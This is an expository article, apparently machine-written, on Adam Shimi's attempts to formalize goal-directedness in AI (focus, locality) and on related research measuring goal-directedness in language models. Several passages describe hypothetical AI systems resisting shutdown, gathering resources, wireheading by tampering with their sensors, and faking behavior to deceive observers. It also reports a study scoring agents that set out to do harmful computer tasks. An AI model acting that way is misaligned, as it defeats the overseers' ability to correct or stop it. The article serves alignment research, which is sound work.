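# Adam Shimi's proposals for formalizing goal-directedness: focus, locality and behavioral statistics

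## What Shimi wanted to define, and why he started from behavior

A system is goal-directed if it acts in pursuit of a goal. People readily say that a dog chasing a ball is goal-directed and the ball is not, but they have no agreed definition to settle harder cases, such as a thermostat or a chess program. A definition matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, because many of the field's arguments about danger concern systems that pursue goals. Such a system would have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal.

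Adam Shimi, then an independent researcher, published several partial definitions of goal-directedness in 2020 and 2021. One, focus, rates how hard a system tries, regardless of its skill. Another, locality, measures how far from the system one must look to check its goal. A third, behavioral sufficient statistics, scores every candidate goal against everything the system would do. Shimi worked on the subject with Joe Collman, Michele Campolo and Sabrina Tang. They describe their posts in *Toying With Goal-Directedness* as not fully polished, and as closer to each author's own ideas than to a group consensus. Shimi later joined the early staff of Conjecture, a London alignment startup that launched in 2022.

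### Every behavior maximizes something

A policy is a rule that gives the action a system takes in each state, or after each history of observations. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, has a policy that takes a board position and returns a move. Its designers improved that policy by reinforcement learning (RL), training by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The program played against versions of itself, got plus one for a win and minus one for a loss, and shifted toward the moves that had led to wins. A utility function generalizes reward by assigning a number to every outcome, or to every history. A system maximizes expected utility if it always picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability.

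The alignment researcher Rohin Shah explained why a system doesn't necessarily have a goal just because its behavior maximizes some utility function. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah 2018) responds to a common argument about very intelligent machines. The argument starts from theorems in decision theory, which show that anyone whose choices fit no utility function is following a strategy that another strategy beats with no downside. People could not expect to spot such a mistake in a system much smarter than they are. The system would therefore look to them like a maximizer of expected utility, and, according to the argument, such maximizers are dangerous.

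Shah's objection was to the last step. Take any policy $\pi$ at all, and define

$$U_\pi(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $a$ is the next action. The system earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less, so the system maximizes $U_\pi$ perfectly. Nobody had to learn anything about the system to reach this conclusion.

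(The construction needs a small patch where an episode can end early. Suppose $\pi$ ends the episode at step 3 and so collects 3. A policy that deviates at step 3, keeps the episode alive and then follows $\pi$ until step 10 collects 9. The fix is to pay nothing after the first deviation.)

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches because a random number generator drives its motors. Its behavior maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot actually does, including breaking when it eventually breaks, and 0 to anything else. One can assign preferences to a thermostat or a rock in the same way. A superintelligent machine that wanted to twitch as much as possible would be alarming, because it would have reason to seize resources that kept it running, but the random robot will not do this. Nor does a small error in such a function lead to disaster. If it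 mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, the worst result is a stubbed toe. The fear of slightly wrong goals applies to a much narrower class of utility functions, and "maximizes some utility function" does not distinguish that class from the rest.

Critics tried to restore the content. Some restricted utility functions to states of the world, excluding the system's own actions, which blocks the construction. Others pointed out that RL on outcomes eliminates policies that run in circles. Both may be good reasons to expect goal-directed AI, but each adds a premise about what the system cares about or how people build it. Shah had claimed only that the theorems do not supply that premise. Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), took the view that coherence depends on the beliefs and preferences a creature actually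 has, so behavior alone cannot show whether the creature is coherent.

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted Shah's point about the robot but proposed a different test, which is whether it is a good idea to model the system as a maximizer. If it is, the system's behavior will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever uses the model. The twitching robot fails this test because one must already know every twitch to write down its utility function.

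This is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. Dennett contrasts it with prediction from physics and prediction from design. We can predict a thermostat from its design, because it closes a switch when the temperature drops, and saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees adds almost nothing. The intentional stance is much more useful for AlphaGo. Hardly anyone can work out its next move from millions of numerical weights, but an opponent who assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules can predict that it will punish a blunder.

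Shah had also tied goals to prediction. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), he compared two flawless players of tic-tac-toe. One searches possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up each position in a giant table. They play identically until somebody reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searcher still plays perfectly, while the player using the table loses to any competent opponent. Shah suggested that a system is goal-directed if, for some goal, one can predict what it does in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. He added that he did not know how to say, in theory, which goals should count.

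### The behavioral thesis

Shimi took this further in a short post of June 2020, arguing that goal-directedness is a property of behavior and not of internal structure. A system's complete behavior is everything it would do in every environment considered. Nobody will ever know this in full, and Shimi said that it might take infinite storage and computation. But he held that if someone did know it, no further fact about the system's internals could raise or lower its goal-directedness. A lookup table and a reasoner that always act alike are therefore equally goal-directed. Shah's two tic-tac-toe players are not a counterexample, because they behave differently once the rules change. To match the reasoner, the table would have to be large enough to hold the right reply under every change of rules as well.

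In practice, people will still compute goal-directedness from a system's internal structure, because source code is usually all they have. Shimi objected to looking there for the definition, by searching a neural network for where its goals are. He also wrote "system" where others write "agent", to counter the instinct to imagine something inside that does the wanting.

Shimi's argument began with Shah's questions of whether powerful AI must be goal-directed and whether making it less so would make it safer. Answering them means using goal-directedness to predict two other properties, safety and competitiveness. Let $b$ be complete behavior, $s$ safety and competitiveness together, and $g$ goal-directedness. The two properties depend only on behavior, so $s=f(b)$, and goal-directedness predicts them, so $s=p(g)$. Shimi explicitly assumed that different levels of goal-directedness always give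 different values of $s$. Then $p$ has an inverse and $g=p^{-1}(f(b))$, which makes goal-directedness a function of behavior.

The derivation is valid, but it proves too much. Its premises also imply that $s$ alone determines $g$, so any two equally safe and equally competitive systems would have to be equally goal-directed.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, challenged that assumption in the comments by comparing goal-directedness to anger. Knowing whether people are angry helps to predict whether they are safe to be around, but two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, because one of them is tired and goes to bed instead of starting a fight. Ngo also thought anger was hard to define by behavior, since people can feign it and much of it involves things like fantasizing about punching someone. Shimi answered that if the aim is to predict punches, and one knows everything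 a person would do in every situation, the difference between real and feigned anger doesn't matter. He conceded that the argument from prediction probably fails, but kept the principle that systems with the same complete behavior should get the same goal-directedness.

Ngo doubted that the principle was worth keeping. Apart from an infinite lookup table, he could not see how anyone would build two generally intelligent systems that always act alike without giving them much the same cognition, and he thought that reasoning from infinite cases misleads people about finite ones. His better example was AlphaGo. The full program searches many possible continuations before it moves, while its value network, the part that estimates who is winning, plays very good Go without any search. An observer would struggle to tell the two apart from their games, but knowing which one is playing helps to predict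 its moves in new positions. This is a strong case for looking inside, but it is compatible with Shimi's view. He had already said that people must look inside in practice, and complete behavior, as he meant it, leaves no unseen positions. The two disagreed about whether it is useful to base a definition on complete behavior when nobody can observe all of it.

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, objected that even if safety depends only on behavior, something that predicts safety need not depend only on behavior. The inference would hold if goal-directedness came between behavior and safety in the causal chain, but Wentworth put it at the start, with goals causing behavior and behavior causing harm. Since different causes can produce the same behavior, behavior alone might not determine whether a system is goal-directed. He added that an AI with no goal could still be dangerous,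 as nuclear weapons are, by making large, irreversible changes too fast for anyone to stop. He thought the main reason to study goals was that humans have them, since alignment means building AI that does what humans want.

Shimi accepted all of this except the last point. He said his questions were about AI, though he later acknowledged that many of his group's examples and intuitions drew on people. He also came to think that his opponents might agree that only behavior matters, but doubt that anyone can say which features of behavior matter without thinking about a system's internals. He still disagreed but had no conclusive argument, and he proposed to try identifying those features without considering internals and see whether he failed.

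Another objection is Shah's problem again: behavior alone does not determine a goal, because the same actions fit both a perfectly rational agent with some goal and an agent that has the opposite goal and always acts against it. Stuart Armstrong had made this point as a "no free lunch" theorem about inferring values, and one commenter applied it to Shimi's plan, arguing that without a normative assumption, one can assign any goal to any system. Shimi replied that he was making a strong normative assumption by taking the intentional stance, and that his focus measure does not give every system the maximum score for every goal. He admitted that two goals might still tie, and that he did not know how to choose between them.

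Philosophers had encountered this difficulty long before. Tugby (2024) examines the "cybernetic" theory of goals, a twentieth-century account with behaviorist roots, and finds reasons to state it in terms of what a system would do under other conditions, which is also what complete behavior consists of. Tugby finds that it is hard to rid this kind of analysis of counterexamples without making it circular or trivial.

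### The 2021 restatement and the mechanistic alternative

By August 2021 Shimi thought his earlier post was confused. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* (Shimi, 2021) makes a more modest claim, that alignment researchers who talk about goal-directedness care about a range of possible behaviors but do not yet know which behaviors belong to it. Even someone who prefers a structural definition would choose the structure so that the system acts in certain ways, so mapping the range helps either way. Shimi denied being a behaviorist, since the intentional stance does ascribe beliefs and desires, based on behavior and circumstances. He repeated that checking a real system probably requires knowledge of its structure, and he now gave weight to what the system's training would justify it in believing. He acknowledged that he could be wrong about whether the range can be formalized, since doing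 so may be impossible or too hard.

A commenter asked about deception, since a goal-directed system could fake almost any behavior for a while. Shimi replied that the system must eventually act toward its goal to achieve it. The definition therefore still holds, because complete behavior includes what the system does after it stops pretending. This is little help to an observer who has seen only the pretense, and Shimi said he was not sure that anyone could detect deception.

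The main rival view defines goal-directedness by mechanism. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021), which came out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute under Evan Hubinger's guidance, counts a system as mechanistically goal-directed if it can be separated into a goal and an optimization process that pursues the goal. The post draws an analogy with automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. For every nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next steps, some deterministic one accepts exactly the same strings, though it usually needs far more internal states. Nondeterminism is therefore a property of the mechanism that can't be inferred from the machine's inputs and outputs. The post conjectures that, for complicated enough goals and varied enough environments, behaviorally goal-directed systems are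 also mechanistically goal-directed.

Shimi broadly agreed with the conjectures but rejected one of the examples, a maze-solver that might be using either good rules of thumb or a systematic search. He pointed out that the two would act the same in the mazes somebody had tried, but not in every maze.

### A challenge to both approaches

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither approach measures anything objective. The behavioral definition they criticize comes from Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), who count a system as goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it optimizes that function. The standard example is a mouse in a maze with cheese. If the cheese is removed, every path is equally good, so random wandering looks the same as pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues prove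 that a system scores zero for any utility function it cannot affect, which covers this case. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is then the highest score available, so all behaviors tie. A tie at zero seems right for a stone but wrong for a mouse that is hunting hard for cheese somebody has removed.

Their point about granularity is more fundamental. The mouse might want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might not want the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. For any goal described with $n$ conditions there is another with $n+1$, and telling the two apart by behavior is hard in general. Any method that scores a list of candidate goals has this problem, including Shimi's. Adding a second mouse makes the goals even harder to infer, because each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, and the computation required grows exponentially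 with the number of possible decisions.

On the mechanistic side, Rajcic and Søgaard discuss *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), in which Xu and Rivera trained classifiers to recognize goal-directedness from a model's internal activations. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems, or even one system, may implement the same goal in many ways. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse can learn to find cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. As a test, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and used a second classifier to predict from the raw weights which task a network had learned. It did no better than chance. This result does not fully support their conclusion that goals are not directly encoded. They concede that the classifier may be at fault, and a failure to read weights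 is little evidence against a method that reads activations.

On Rajcic and Søgaard's account, a measurement shows how well a modeling framework fits a system, and several frameworks may fit equally well. Dennett's stance already suggests this, and Shimi had adopted it, so the argument is less of a problem for him than for someone who expects to find the goal encoded in the network. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather place AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch for features such as persistence, without first deciding what the goal is. They would still accept the existing measures as tools in suitable settings if researchers stated the assumptions behind them explicitly.

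## Focus: measuring how hard a system tries, apart from how well it does

In *Focus* (3 June 2020), Shimi wanted a measure of how much a system is trying, separate from its competence, and he called it focus. The post opens with the example of AlphaGo, which consistently loses at Go to AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program. AlphaGo chooses its moves in these games just as it did against Lee Sedol, and it would be odd to say that it has stopped trying to win. Shimi was answering people who take the intentional stance toward AlphaGo and then read that stance as a prediction that AlphaGo will win. On that reading a weak player is less goal-directed than a strong one, which Shimi thought was wrong. He allowed that some minimum of competence might be necessary, since it is debatable whether someone who plays badly enough is trying to win at all.

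### The construction

Shimi measures the focus of a policy $\pi$ towards a goal $G$, which is a set of states. For Go, $G$ could contain every final position in which the system has won. Shimi turns the goal into a reward of 1 in each state inside $G$ and 0 in every other state. He then defines $\mathrm{Pol}_G$ as the set of all policies that RL can produce when it trains on this reward. This set includes half-trained policies, so it can include ones that play badly.

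The next ingredient is a distance $d$ between policies. If both policies are deterministic, one can take the share of states in which they choose different actions (the Hamming distance). For policies that randomize, Shimi suggested something based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Focus is the inverse of the distance from the system to the nearest member of the collection:

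$$\text{focus}(\pi,G)=\frac{1}{\min_{\pi'\in \mathrm{Pol}_G} d(\pi,\pi')}$$

A policy that disagrees with its nearest trained neighbor in a quarter of all states has a focus of 4, and one that disagrees in a hundredth of them has a focus of 100. A policy in the collection of trained policies is at distance 0, which we can treat as maximal focus. AlphaGo was trained to win, so it has maximal focus even if it loses.

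One commenter doubted that any distance could track similarity of behavior, because flipping the sign of a single number in a neural network may ruin the network's behavior. Shimi replied that he was comparing the actions policies take, not the code or weights that produce them. This fits his view that goal-directedness is a property of behavior.

### Two goals in a chain

Michele Campolo, one of Shimi's collaborators, proposed a test case with $N$ states in a row. In each state the system can step forward or jump back to state 1. One system trains with a reward only in state $k$, and another with a reward only in state $k+1$. Once fully trained, the first walks to state $k$, jumps back and repeats, while the second does the same with state $k+1$. Their policies differ only in state $k$, so the distance between them is $1/N$, which is 0.1 for 10 states and 0.001 for 1,000. With 1,000 states,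 the first system's focus toward the second system's goal is therefore at least 1,000, even though it never reaches state $k+1$.

Shimi thought that behavior might simply be unable to distinguish the two goals. That seems too pessimistic, because the second system visits state $k+1$ on every lap and the first never does. The trouble is that the distance gives equal weight to all $N$ states, including the hundreds that neither system ever enters. Suppose we weight states by how often the first system visits them. If $k=3$, it spends a third of its time in state 3, so the distance is $1/3$ however long the chain is. (The price is that we then ignore what a system would do in states it never visits, and Shimi's notion of complete behavior includes those.)

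The example also made Shimi notice that he had left out the environment. RL training requires one, and two goals that are hard to distinguish in one environment may lead to different behavior in another.

### Which trained policies count

Shimi himself noticed a problem with letting RL start from any initial policy and train for any amount of time. Training could start from the system's own policy and run for zero steps, so every policy would belong to $\mathrm{Pol}_G$ for every goal, and every system would have maximal focus. He suggested requiring a minimum amount of training, perhaps enough to update the estimated value of every state, or of every action in every state, at least once.

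Rohin Shah pointed out that this gives the reference policies too much information. Suppose someone who wants to eat sweet things tries an unfamiliar fruit and finds it bitter. Trying it was sensible, but every policy in the reference set has already learned about the fruit and would avoid it, so the bite counts as a departure from the goal. Shimi accepted the example and added that focus could still be high if such mistakes were rare. Joe Collman, another collaborator, objected that the condition was either too strict or too lax. A program that has visited every position in Go will be extremely capable, so focus would depend on competence again. If the program instead uses a neural network, one update can change its estimates for positions it has never seen, so it can meet the condition after very little training. Shimi said that he no longer believed in the condition and had no good replacement.

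He also had to decide which RL methods to include, and he considered restricting the set to one, such as SARSA. In its simplest, tabular form, SARSA keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state $s$ and action $a$, estimating the future reward from taking that action there. After the system acts, receives reward $r$, arrives in state $s'$ and chooses its next action $a'$, the method adjusts one entry:

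$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma\, Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action. Each update changes only one table entry, so learning that one fruit is bitter doesn't affect how the system treats a similar fruit. Shah regards generalizing to new situations as a key feature of goal-directedness, and tabular SARSA has no mechanism for it.

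Shimi answered that he had meant all RL methods, some of which do generalize. But "all RL methods" includes rigged ones, such as Shah's example of a method that outputs one particular policy if the goal is $G$ and otherwise does ordinary RL. With a rigged method for each policy, every policy has maximal focus again. Excluding such methods requires an account of what makes training genuine, and nobody in the discussion had one. Shimi concluded that RL might be the wrong tool. He still thought focus could be computed without measuring competence, but said he did not yet know how.

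### Goals that are too easy

Even with a perfect reference set, the goal made up of every possible state would always get the maximum, because every policy is optimal when all states pay 1. Focus is not like probability, where goals compete for a fixed total. Shimi therefore wanted to weight each goal's focus by its triviality. The goal of all states is trivial, a goal of exactly one state is not trivial at all, and a modest focus toward a demanding goal should count for more than an enormous focus toward an empty one. He gave no formula. Size is also an imperfect guide, since a single state can be trivial if every path ends there, as a ball ends up at the bottom of a bowl. (Shimi redefined triviality in 2021.)

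Collman raised a related worry about goals joined by "or". A system that fetches bananas should not count as maximally focused on "fetch bananas or win at chess". He proposed letting the goal specify target states for each of many environments and scoring the system by the environment where it does worst. In a room that has no bananas but has a chessboard one move from checkmate, a system focused on the combined goal would make the move, while the banana-fetcher might not.

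Shimi liked the idea but said it did not solve the problem. He claimed that adding states to a goal can never lower a system's focus toward it, and that only a penalty on large goals would help.

This claim isn't generally true. One counterexample is a corridor with a target at each end and seven cells between them, where a system always walks right. Its distance to the goal "right end" is 0. If the goal is enlarged to "either end" and later rewards count for less, as they usually do in RL, the fully trained policy walks to the nearer end. That policy goes left from the three cells closest to the left target, where the system goes right, so the distance rises to $3/7$ and focus falls from the maximum to about 2.3. A policy that reaches the smaller goal also reaches the larger one, but it may do so inefficiently.

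Shimi's rule still holds if training doesn't reward speed. It can also hold if $\mathrm{Pol}_G$ includes a half-trained policy that found the right-hand target first and never tried going left. In either case the rule depends on the choice of training, so Collman's proposal is stronger than Shimi granted. But under that proposal, a system that fails in one strange environment gets a low score everywhere, which looks a lot like measuring competence.

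### Working back from behavior

Tan Zhi-Xuan, a researcher at MIT, replied to Shimi's post with a paper that separates trying from succeeding without any trained reference policies. The paper went online ten days after the post but grew out of work already under way. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) infer goals from behavior that may end in failure. In one example, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key to get closer to the gem, when it needed to collect two more keys first, and gets stuck. An observer can still infer that it wanted the blue gem, because it ignored the door to the red gem and unlocked the first door to the blue one.

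Their model agent plans only as far as a random budget allows. The budget caps how many states it can examine before acting, and its search favors states that seem cheap to reach and close to the goal. It follows the resulting partial plan, then plans again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The observer applies Bayes' rule,

$$P(g\mid o)\propto P(g)\,P(o\mid g)$$

where $g$ is a goal, $o$ is the observed behavior, and $P(o\mid g)$ adds up all the plans, including bad ones, that could have led an agent with that goal to act this way. In practice the algorithm tracks a limited number of guesses, each a goal paired with a plan, and gives more weight to those that predict the next observation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report better results than a standard method for inferring rewards from behavior, often with orders of magnitude less computation.

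Zhi-Xuan noted that the model separates two kinds of limitation: the search budget, which corresponds roughly to effort, and the quality of the agent's guesses about which states are promising, which corresponds to competence. Shimi thought the paper handled cleanly and formally what he had pointed at only vaguely. But the model faces a version of his difficulty over RL methods. Reviewers for NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, worried that the observer must already know what planning strategy the agent uses. Also, because the probabilities must sum to one over the listed goals, the model will infer a goal from the list even for a robot that twitches at random.

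Xu and Rivera drop the question of which goal a system has and ask whether its policy looks like the product of any goal. They compare two ways of generating a policy: choosing actions at random, or drawing a random reward function and finding a policy that does well on it. Goal-directedness is the ratio

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid \text{random reward})}{P(\pi\mid \text{random actions})}$$

They estimate this ratio by training a classifier on an equal mix of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives probability $p$ that a policy came from a reward, the ratio is $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4. A variant uses sparse rewards, which are nonzero in only a few places, on the theory that these demand more foresight. They also allow near-optimal policies, for example by stopping training early, much as Shimi allowed half-trained ones.

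In 10,000 small random environments, the best clue that a policy came from a reward was that it seldom stayed in one state. Results were worse in a simulated taxi game. Xu and Rivera scrambled 70 to 80 actions in trained taxi policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the classifiers rated the damaged policies about as goal-directed as the originals. They took this as evidence that the classifiers might be detecting something else, such as how often a policy stays where it is. They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on either one random token (a word or piece of a word) per text or every token. A classifier reading the model's activations could tell which training it had received, even on a new dataset. This shows that the classifier can detect sparse training, but the link between sparse training and trying is still a hypothesis.

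### Comparing a system with its own best

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a system with what it could have done if it had used its abilities fully. Their definition is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{V_{\text{actual}}-V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}}-V_{\text{random}}}$$

Each $V$ is an average total reward on the task: $V_{\text{actual}}$ is what the system earns, $V_{\text{random}}$ is what random actions earn, and $V_{\text{best}}$ is the most that any policy with the system's capabilities could earn. If random actions build a 15 cm tower, the model builds a 17 cm one, and it was capable of building an 18 cm one, the score is $2/3$. AlphaGo can get the maximum score even if it loses to AlphaZero. Shah, a co-author of the paper, would also have less reason to object in the bitter fruit case, because the system is compared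 with a policy that has the same limits.

To estimate those limits, the researchers split tasks into parts and tested each part alone. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two of the three, four or five blocks it was given. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model could measure it as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations, adding the model's errors from that test to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with interference from random actions and Wikipedia excerpts.

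The experiments covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per model for each task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than the others when it also had to plan one, so it scored lower on goal-directedness. The ranking of models was roughly the same across tasks, which is some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable trait. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rankings may not hold for current ones.

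The method assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model doesn't try hard on the small tasks, it will seem less capable than it is, and its score will be too high. The method also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a model trained to finish quickly may look lazy when it is pursuing a different goal. One rival explanation is that models get worse as conversations get longer. The researchers tested this by leading the Gemini models through the parts of a task in one long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

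Everitt and colleagues criticize earlier work for confusing goal-directedness with performance, and they cite a 2021 literature review by Shimi, Campolo and Collman as an example. Shimi had made the same criticism in the focus post, which they do not cite. Xu and Rivera also cite the review but not the post, so the citations don't show that either paper built on focus.

The distinction matters for safety because a system that tries to do harm and fails can look like one that didn't try. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 90 computer tasks that were harmful in context, ambiguous or impossible, and scored separately whether an agent set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it finished. Llama-3.2-11B set out to do it in 88.8% of tasks and finished in 17.7%. The figures for Claude Opus 4 were 63.3% and 38.9%. Llama would look safer if only completed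 harm were counted, even though it tried more often and finished less because it was less capable.

Asking models about their motivation gives a weaker signal. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five models rate their motivation for tasks from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated with overall performance at 0.33 to 0.41 and with effort at 0.31 to 0.44. A language model scored both performance and effort from the same answers, so the effort score is not independent of success. Prompts that called a task futile or meaningless reliably reduced effort and performance, while encouraging prompts helped only some models. Everitt and colleagues had also found that encouragement brought Gemini 2.0 Flash only part of the way to its estimated best performance.

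*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, making the same mistake each time, and variance, inconsistency from one attempt to the next. It treats bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. But a false belief can also produce the same mistake every time, as when someone with an out-of-date map keeps taking the same wrong turn.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B walk to a goal square through grids of up to 15 by 15 cells. They trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. They attribute a substantial share of the failures to an imprecise map rather than to a lack of goal-directedness.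 Some of the wrong moves probably fit the reconstructed grid by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often two good ones. In preliminary tests, altering the activations at the single layers and positions from which they had decoded the map did not change the model's moves, so they could not show that the model was using it.

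## Locality: how far from the system its goal reaches

Focus measures how hard a system pursues a goal, whatever the goal is. In *Locality of goals* (2020), Shimi started from a goal-directed system with a known goal and asked what kind of goal it is, because different kinds cause different safety problems. A system with a goal about its own inputs has a reason to wirehead, meaning to satisfy the goal by tampering with its inputs or internal state instead of changing the world. If the goal is about the outside world, tampering doesn't help achieve it, but the system may gather resources and destroy things that aren't part of the goal. Shimi proposed capturing this difference with one measure, the distance one must look from the system to check whether it has achieved its goal.

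### Thermostats and boundaries

Shimi got the idea from two ways of classifying goals. One comes from Dennett, whose intentional stance lets us attribute a few beliefs and desires even to a thermostat. Dennett adds that these have very little content, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, wired to different equipment, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. At most it believes that something is too high or too low and that a certain action will correct it. Shimi concluded that a thermostat's goal is about the state of its sensor and nothing further away.

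If we add a camera, GPS and some ability to reason to the thermostat, it becomes harder to find another job it could do unchanged, because it would detect being moved to a train and respond. Dennett argues that with enough additions, we can say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. Human goals are tied to the world in the same way, so Shimi counted them as less local than a thermostat's.

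The example mixes the information a system has with the goal it pursues, though. The richer thermostat has more information about the room, but it might still aim only at a sensor reading. Shimi said that locality is about how much a system cares about the world beyond its inputs, not how it models that world.

The other classification came from a conversation with Evan Hubinger. It assumes a Cartesian boundary, a line that separates the system, with its inputs and outputs, from everything else. A goal can be a function of the environment, as most human goals are, or of the input, as with the plain thermostat. It can be a function of the output, as with a robot that just twitches and makes no effort to keep twitching, or of the system's internals, as when a very depressed person wants only to feel good. Many goals depend on more than one of these, and Shimi suggested describing them by how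 much they depend on each.

In the comments, Shimi traced his intuition to distributed computing, in which many linked computers solve a problem together. Each computer starts with its own data and exchanges messages with its neighbors in rounds, so after $t$ rounds it can have information only about computers up to $t$ links away. Locality in that field therefore measures both how many rounds a problem takes and how far away the information can be that each computer needs to work out its part of the answer.

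### Measuring the distance

Take a model of the world that includes the system, and let $r$ be the radius of the smallest ball, centered on the system, that contains everything needed to check the goal. Then

$$\text{locality}=\frac{1}{r}$$

Shimi gave no distances for his three example goals, so the figures here are rough estimates. Checking "my sensor reaches the number 23" means looking at a sensor perhaps 5 cm away, so the locality is $1/0.05=20$ per meter. Keeping a room at 23 °C might require looking 5 meters away, for a locality of 0.2. Checking that nobody anywhere dies of cancer means looking as far as the other side of the Earth, about 12,700 km in a straight line, for a locality of about $8\times10^{-8}$. Shimi thought these broad classes mattered more than exact distances, so the center's position within the system probably doesn't matter. He called the post a first exploration,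 far from a formalization.

If the model includes time, the ball also extends into the past and the future. Shimi imagined a series of twitching robots, like the ones in Shah's argument. The first just twitches. The next wants to twitch as much as possible over the coming second, the one after that over the coming two seconds, and so on up to a robot whose goal covers the whole future. Only robots near the end of the series have a reason to care whether somebody will switch them off next week.

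Shimi distinguished short-sighted goals from short-term ones. Wanting an ice cream is short-term because the goal disappears once the person has eaten one. Keeping the world at peace is long-term because it is never finished. A long-term goal can still be short-sighted. One example is eating an ice cream within four hours of every moment, before or after. Checking this goal at any one moment only requires looking four hours in each direction. But the goal covers all times, so checking that the system has fully achieved it requires looking at the entire future, which gives a locality of zero. To keep the distinction, one would have to measure the distance needed to check the goal at a single moment, which the definition doesn't specify.

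Goals that are near in space but far-reaching in time also complicate the safety claim, because they can carry the risks of both near and distant goals. For example, a system whose goal is to keep its sensor reading 23 forever has a reason to tamper with the sensor, since the goal is about its input. It also has a reason to resist shutdown and to keep people away from the sensor, which are the instrumental subgoals that Shimi associated with distant goals.

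### Who checks, and how surely

In the longest comment on the post, a numbered list of doubts, the commenter first asked whether the distance depends on where people check that the goal has been achieved or where the system checks. Suppose people can tell by reading a memory cell 30 cm from the system, but the system itself must consult another cell 200 miles away. The commenter thought the 200 miles should count, because the system will try to exert influence over that distance. One would then have to find out where the system needs to look according to its own model, and measure the distance to that place in our model.

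The distance also depends on what happens. Keeping a room above 23 degrees is a fairly local goal, but it stops being local if someone moves the room across the continent, or cuts it into four pieces and sends each to a different galaxy. Someone could also split up the system and put a part of it beside whatever needs checking, which would make any goal look local. The commenter expected that with worst cases included, nearly every goal about the environment would have a locality of zero and every other goal a locality of about one. A number would then add little to Hubinger's categories. Using the typical distance instead of the worst one would avoid this, but the result would depend on which situations count as typical.

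Certainty causes a similar problem. Nobody can be completely sure of having eaten an ice cream, since a magician or a virtual reality machine might have produced the experience. If the goal is to eat one with certainty, no amount of looking is enough. The commenter proposed fixing a probability $p$ and asking how far the system must look to be at least that confident. The level of confidence a system requires therefore also matters for safety, since a system that requires 99.9999% may look much further than one that requires 95%.

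The opposite problem is that almost every goal is nearby if memory counts. A system can check most goals by consulting its own memory, and it has to do this for a complicated goal because it cannot perceive all the parts at once. Memory is a valid test as long as the system doesn't tamper with it.

The radius also doesn't measure how much of the world a goal involves. Caring about one vase on the far side of the galaxy gets the same score as caring about the whole galaxy. Shimi offered an alternative definition, in which the ball can be centered anywhere and the score is its radius plus the distance from its center to the system. He expected this to give similar numbers. The smallest such sum always equals $r$, because a ball of radius $s$ centered $d$ away fits inside a ball of radius $d+s$ around the system. The alternative therefore also scores the vase and the galaxy the same.

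The commenter proposed covering the relevant places with several balls, each of at least some minimum size, and adding up their radii. The vase then needs only a small ball, while the galaxy needs an enormous one. But a vase across the galaxy gets the same score as a vase on the desk, so the sum doesn't measure distance, which was its purpose. The commenter's other suggestion, to measure distance and size separately, avoids this problem.

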